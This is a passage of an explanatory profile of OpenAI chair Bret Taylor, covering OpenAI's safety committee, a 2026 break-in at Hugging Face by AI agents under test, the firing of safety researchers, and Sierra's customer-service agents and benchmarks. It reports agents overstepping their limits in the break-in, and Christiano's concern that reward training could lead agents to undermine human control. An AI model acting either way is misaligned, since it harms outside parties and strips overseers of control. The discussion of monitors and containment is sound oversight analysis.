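The board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same week as Taylor's exchange with Toner. Taylor chaired it, and Altman, D'Angelo and Seligman were members. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices and make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to review practices he was responsible for as chief executive.

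That September, OpenAI turned its safety committee into an independent "Board oversight committee" with authority to delay model launches over safety concerns, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. Altman and Taylor left, and Kolter, who had joined the board a month earlier, became chair. "Independent" here means independent of management, since all the members were still OpenAI directors.

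A year later, the attorneys general made safety central to their talks with the board about the restructuring. In a September 2025 letter, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings raised the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both after long conversations with ChatGPT. They told the board that whatever safeguards were in place had not worked, and asked what OpenAI was doing to protect children and other users. Taylor replied that the company was heartbroken by the deaths, was committed to addressing the officials' concerns, and treated safety as its highest priority. OpenAI introduced parental controls later that month.

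In October the officials attached conditions to their approval. The committee had to remain part of the nonprofit, with a chair who does not sit on the for-profit's board but can attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives. OpenAI also agreed to keep taking steps to reduce risks to teenagers. *OpenAI Report Card* says the nonprofit must give the committee adequate staff and resources but doubts that it has done so, citing Not For Private Gain's earlier warning about relying on a handful of part-time directors.

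### How the committee can stop a release

Before a major release, OpenAI's staff test the model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with thresholds in the company's risk policy. Management then briefs the committee. If the members are not satisfied, they can demand further protections or delay the release until staff have dealt with the problem. Under the 2025 agreement with California, they can do this even when the company's thresholds would allow the release.

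Suppose staff judge a model's hacking ability to be just below the level that calls for extra safeguards. The company's policy would allow the release, but the committee could still decide the margin is too narrow and order more safeguards first.

The committee's power to stop a release is considerable on paper. No public account has emerged of it blocking a model, although it would have little reason to announce that it had sent one back for more testing. Its weakness is that members mostly learn about a model from the company they oversee, and Toner and McCauley complained that the company's chief executive had not told directors the truth. If a briefing left something out, the committee would not know that it needed to act.

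Kolter, the committee's chair, testified for OpenAI at the trial. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he said, according to KTVU. He estimated that about 200 people worked on safety there, in several teams. As chair he has seen more than almost any outsider, but he was also describing a system he is responsible for overseeing.

By contrast, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, told the jury that the company had grown more focused on products and that in late 2024 it had dissolved her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI. She had also worried that the directors who joined after the 2023 firing lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded one of the teams Kolter named, the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin,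 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Why Paul Christiano joined

Christiano brought the committee the kind of experience that Campbell had found missing. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on how to make AI systems act as people intend, known as alignment, and he later advised the US government on testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would keep his government post but recuse himself in that role from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Taylor said Christiano would strengthen the board's oversight.

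In his own statement, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He thinks AI may soon do AI research by itself, which could speed up progress enormously. Developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, and he fears this could teach them to undermine human control. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI," was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

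He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion." But he refused to let his appointment count as an endorsement, and wrote that the world should judge AI companies by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. *OpenAI Report Card* treats his appointment as a public relations move, made about six weeks before the attorneys general's deadline. The timing was convenient, but a company looking only for good publicity would be unlikely to choose a director who says on joining that its industry might lose control of its technology.

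### The Hugging Face break-in

By then, the committee was already dealing with a serious failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced a review with "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee." OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI would publish what it learned.

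In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also stopped research involving its Astra model and hacking until that work could meet a stricter security standard. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November the company was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses and had concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

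These were costly steps for a company preparing to sell shares. Public accounts attribute them to OpenAI but do not show whether the committee ordered them, recommended them or only heard about them. Neither Taylor nor the committee appears to have commented publicly on the break-in itself. Board committees usually work in private, so this silence is not evidence that they did nothing.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

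The committee soon faced a direct appeal. At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust." The company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of violations of its rules on handling information (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

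The three give different accounts. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says "talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, access she had been given for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on an agreement to preserve "monitorability," the ability to check what an AI model is doing, partly by reading its written reasoning.

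Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent their response, a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In it, they deny leaking to the press and argue that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside safety auditors a place inside the company, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for working with outside experts. They also say that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it.

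If that is right, some directors knew about at least part of the work before the company fired him. But this is the researchers' account, and OpenAI has not published its detailed evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which side is correct. The request for clear rules has merit either way, because staff who do not know what they may tell an auditor will tend to say less, which makes the auditor less useful to the committee. No public reply from Taylor, the board or the committee has been found.

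### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported. Thirteen months earlier, the state's attorney general had let the restructuring go ahead partly because of the safety conditions. Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI published its account of the new safeguards.

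Neither Taylor nor the committee appears to have commented publicly on the suit, and directors of a company facing a lawsuit often leave comment to its lawyers. The case could still reveal more about the committee than its members have volunteered. If it goes ahead, the state can ask for internal records, which may show what the committee knew about the tests before July and what it told management to do.

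## What does Taylor say about AI, and does his own company give him a conflict of interest?

Taylor has kept quiet about the Hugging Face break-in, but he talks at length about AI as chief executive of Sierra. In November 2026 he and his co-founder Clay Bavor announced in *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) that Sierra was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. The valuation had almost doubled since May, according to Stanciuc's *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (2026). Because Sierra sells AI agents, Taylor's predictions about them are also predictions about the market for his own product.

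### What a Sierra agent does

Sierra's agents talk to customers by phone or chat for companies such as the home security firm ADT and the broadcaster SiriusXM. In *Sierra CEO Bret Taylor on why the AI bubble feels like the dotcom boom*, a September 2025 episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, Taylor gave Alex Heath an example from retail. A customer sends in a photo of damaged goods, and the agent decides the warranty claim, connects to the retailer's inventory system and sends out a replacement without an employee's involvement. He said an agent could also refinance a home from start to finish.

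An agent that can ship goods or change accounts needs tighter checks than one that only answers questions. Sierra uses deterministic guardrails and supervisor models. The guardrails are fixed rules in ordinary code, which might block any refund above a set amount. The supervisors are separate AI models that check the agent's work. Taylor said one reply can take more than 20 calls to AI models from several providers. Spoken conversations also bring more mundane problems. A transcription error matters far more in an account number than in the word "and", and agents often stop talking when a car horn sounds because they treat it as an interruption.

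Taylor's predictions for AI agents have become more ambitious. In 2024 he expected the AI wave to produce at least ten "meaningful" enterprise software companies, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor talks AI agents*. In March 2026 he explained why the smartphone era might end, on Cheeky Pint's *Bret Taylor of Sierra on AI agents*.

### Why Sierra charges for results

Business software companies usually charge a subscription. Sierra instead charges most of its clients a fee when the agent resolves a case by itself, and nothing when the agent has to pass the customer to a person. Taylor compares this to paying salespeople a commission. He told Heath that in a conventional software project, the vendor has already made its sale and the consultants may be billing by the hour, so only the client cares whether the system works.

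Sierra's fee aligns its interests with its client's, but not necessarily with the caller's. Sierra lists "a subscriber saved" among the results it charges for, so it can earn money by talking someone out of canceling. It doesn't charge for transfers, which also gives it a reason to avoid handing over callers who would be better off with a person. Call centers that pay staff to retain subscribers have the same problem. Sierra's clients can set rules against it, though they also profit when subscribers stay.

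### How reliable an agent has to be

Sierra's researchers designed one of the standard tests of such agents. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an AI model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. The agent talks to this customer, follows a written policy and uses software tools to look up or change records. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that cancels the wrong order fails even if the conversation was pleasant. The retail part has 115 tasks, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can alter records, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents.

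The researchers also introduced pass^k, which measures consistency as the chance that an agent completes the same task in all k attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k trials that contain only successes. The score is the average over all tasks.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. At 99% per attempt, that chance is still only 92%. At either rate, a company whose agent handles the same request thousands of times a day would see failures daily.

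The measure also separates agents with the same average success rate. One agent might have a 90% chance of completing each task, while another always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. Both average 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The second is much easier to manage, because a company can find the task the agent fails and assign it to staff.

In 2024 even leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Those scores are outdated because much stronger models have replaced the ones tested, but researchers still use the test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it as well suited to measuring reliability because customer service exposes realistic failures, such as wrong information, policy violations and unfinished transactions.

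Taylor told Heath that Sierra had "basically a 100 percent success rate" in taking clients from a trial to live use. That figure measures whether companies adopt the product, not how often its agents handle conversations correctly.

### A bubble and a lasting change

In the same interview, Taylor said AI would transform the economy and create enormous value. He also said AI was in a bubble and many people would lose a lot of money. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman held the same opinion. Taylor compared AI with the internet companies of the late 1990s. Investors in the grocery delivery company Webvan lost money, those who held on to Amazon did very well, and businesses such as Instacart later made Webvan's idea work. Many of the companies that laid fiber-optic cable went bankrupt, but their cable stayed in the ground and later owners used it.

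The two claims can both be true because investors can pay too much for a technology that still has a lasting effect on what people do. The fiber was useful, but the people who paid for it did not get their money back.

By early December 2026, the large-scale losses he predicted had not arrived. Sierra's valuation had tripled from the $10 billion it was worth in the week of the interview, and OpenAI's had risen too. Taylor's emphasis had shifted. In Sierra's November 2026 funding announcement, he and Bavor mentioned the fear that AI investment would not earn enough and answered, "Our experience tells a different story." They pointed to old, heavily regulated clients such as BNY, founded in 1784, and to more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue. A funding announcement is an unlikely place to warn of a bubble, although he gave his 2025 warning in the same week that Sierra raised money.

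Sierra's clients are good evidence that companies find agents useful, but much weaker evidence that the company is worth its price. Its $30 billion valuation is up to 75 times its annual recurring revenue, which makes sense only if the company grows many times larger. Rising valuations are not evidence against a bubble either, because prices also rise during a bubble.

### Customer-service jobs

Taylor's case for AI agents rests on the cost of a customer service call. He said a call handled by a person costs roughly $10 to $20, which for most consumer brands is more than the average customer brings in. AI can cut that cost by a factor of ten to a hundred, he said, so companies could keep the savings or talk to their customers far more often. He expects customer service to be "completely transformed and upended," but in the Decoder interview he spoke mostly about companies and callers and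 said little about the people who now answer the phones.

More conversations would not by themselves protect those people. If AI resolves half of all contacts, the total must double to leave humans the same amount of work, and if it resolves 80%, the total must grow fivefold. The extra conversations Taylor has in mind also become affordable because no human handles them.

Call-center employment appears to have declined, though only modestly so far. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, put global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, with the steepest drop in the latest one. Before that run, it had not fallen year over year since at least 2009. The timing alone does not prove that AI is responsible. But in middle-income countries, call-center jobs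 tracked other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing, which a general slump in office hiring would not explain.

Revelio Labs also followed workers who changed jobs. Only 10.8% of them moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data roles, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

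The Philippines is the main counterexample. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). One possible reason is that AI makes it easier to move work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly." Philippine employment could then rise even as the global total falls. The Philippine figure also covers much more than call centers. Taylor seems right that AI is changing this work, but the early evidence gives little reason to expect that most of the workers will move up to better jobs.

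### Programming and computer science

Taylor speaks more personally about programming, his own trade. Colleagues like to tell a story, which he calls mostly true, that he rewrote Google Maps over a weekend. In September 2025 he thought an AI agent could probably do the same "in a couple of years." Fourteen months later, he and Bavor wrote that Silicon Valley had gone within 12 months from writing code by hand to having AI write it.

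Asked whether students should still choose computer science, he told Heath, "I think the answer's yes, but honestly no one really knows." His argument that writing code is not the hardest part of software offers some support for the yes. Someone must then maintain the code, he said, keep it secure and adapt it when the rules change. But Farnam Street, which also interviewed him for a podcast, summarizes his view as predicting that most current software practices will be obsolete within two years.

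### AGI and its risks

Taylor's definition of AGI has changed. In 2025 he said that AI had already reached what he would have called AGI three years earlier. His newer standard is that models equal or exceed human intelligence in almost all domains of digital technology and ideas. He leaves out the physical world because, he argues, inventing a therapy is different from running a clinical trial. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so a model could meet Taylor's standard but not the Charter's.

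Taylor said he looked forward to "the first true scientific breakthrough to come from an AGI," and thought it would happen in the next couple of years. He added that he did not know and that OpenAI's researchers could answer better.

Taylor's main point about risk was that people cannot directly check a system that reasons better than they do, so they will need technology to monitor it, just as cars and aircraft already have automatic monitors for things too fast for a person to follow. Sierra's supervisor models do this on a small scale. But an aircraft monitor checks for known faults, while an AI supervisor may share the blind spots of the model it monitors. Taylor acknowledged the difficulty by asking how important it is for a human to understand a system if a supervisor AI can, but he did not answer the question. He also gave no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, though his fellow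 director Christiano later did, and he did not name a danger that should make OpenAI stop.

### Customer, neighbor or competitor?

Sierra adapts and combines other companies' models rather than training large ones from scratch. In February 2024 Taylor told Robison, "We're customers with OpenAI in addition to a number of others." Sierra still advertises a "constellation of models," but its November 2026 announcement doesn't name the suppliers. Using several suppliers makes Sierra less dependent on OpenAI, but it also gives Sierra an interest in cheap, interchangeable models, which OpenAI does not share.

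Taylor told Robison that he saw no inherent conflict, because his work at OpenAI was governance rather than daily operations, and because Sierra operated at "a slightly higher altitude," selling a product to businesses instead of building AGI. The second reason assumes a fairly stable boundary between companies that build models and companies that apply them. In his Lenny's Podcast interview, *Bret Taylor on Sierra* (2025), Taylor also discussed how the AI market will divide.

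The line between OpenAI's business and Sierra's has since become less clear. According to Dominguez (2026), in *Sierra Hits a $30B Valuation*, OpenAI was one of several companies that launched programs in 2026 to place engineers with business clients and help them use AI. Sierra also helps clients build and launch agents. Both companies now want large businesses to pay them for making AI work, though they may not be bidding for the same contracts.

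Critics can cite Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, as a precedent. He left OpenAI's board in 2023 because of his investments in other AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Chairman Bret Taylor Launches AI Chatbot Startup Sierra*. Taylor's tie to another AI company is closer than an investor's, because he runs it.

It is not publicly known whether Taylor also owns OpenAI shares. The nonprofit's tax filing, apparently for 2024 and available through ProPublica, shows that he received nothing from the nonprofit and $140,000 from related organizations, the same as D'Angelo and Desmond-Hellmann. But Fortune (2024) reported that the previous year's filing left out equity-based pay, so a form that lists no shares doesn't show that he owns none. Altman has said the board needed a majority of directors with no stake in the company, according to The Star's *OpenAI chair says board has discussed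 equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman* (2024), but that doesn't establish whether any particular director has one.

Sierra is his larger financial interest. At its latest valuation, a 1% stake in the company is worth $300 million on paper, about 2,000 times his recorded annual fee.

### What recusal can cure

Taylor's answer is to recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap." Douglas Chia, a corporate governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, told Fortune (2023) that a director with a conflict usually discloses it, then leaves the room and does not vote when the matter comes up.

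Recusal works well for a single, identifiable decision. Taylor could step out if OpenAI's board were considering a special price for Sierra or the purchase of one of Sierra's rivals. It is less suited to general strategy, because the price of OpenAI's models, the date of the next release and the push to sell agents to businesses all affect Sierra and are much of what the board exists to discuss. If Taylor stayed out of all these discussions, the board would often lack its chair, but if he stepped out only for dealings with Sierra itself, most of the conflict would remain.

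Recusal also cannot make Taylor forget any OpenAI plans for business customers he hears about as chair, so he cannot entirely set them aside when he decides what Sierra builds next, even if he never passes on a document. No public record shows how often he has recused himself or who decides when he should.

The other directors would normally judge whether Taylor's two jobs had become incompatible. One of them, Robin Vince, who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, runs BNY, which Sierra names as a client. Vince would therefore be judging the head of one of his bank's suppliers. A software contract is a small matter for a bank of that size, and nothing suggests that it has influenced him.
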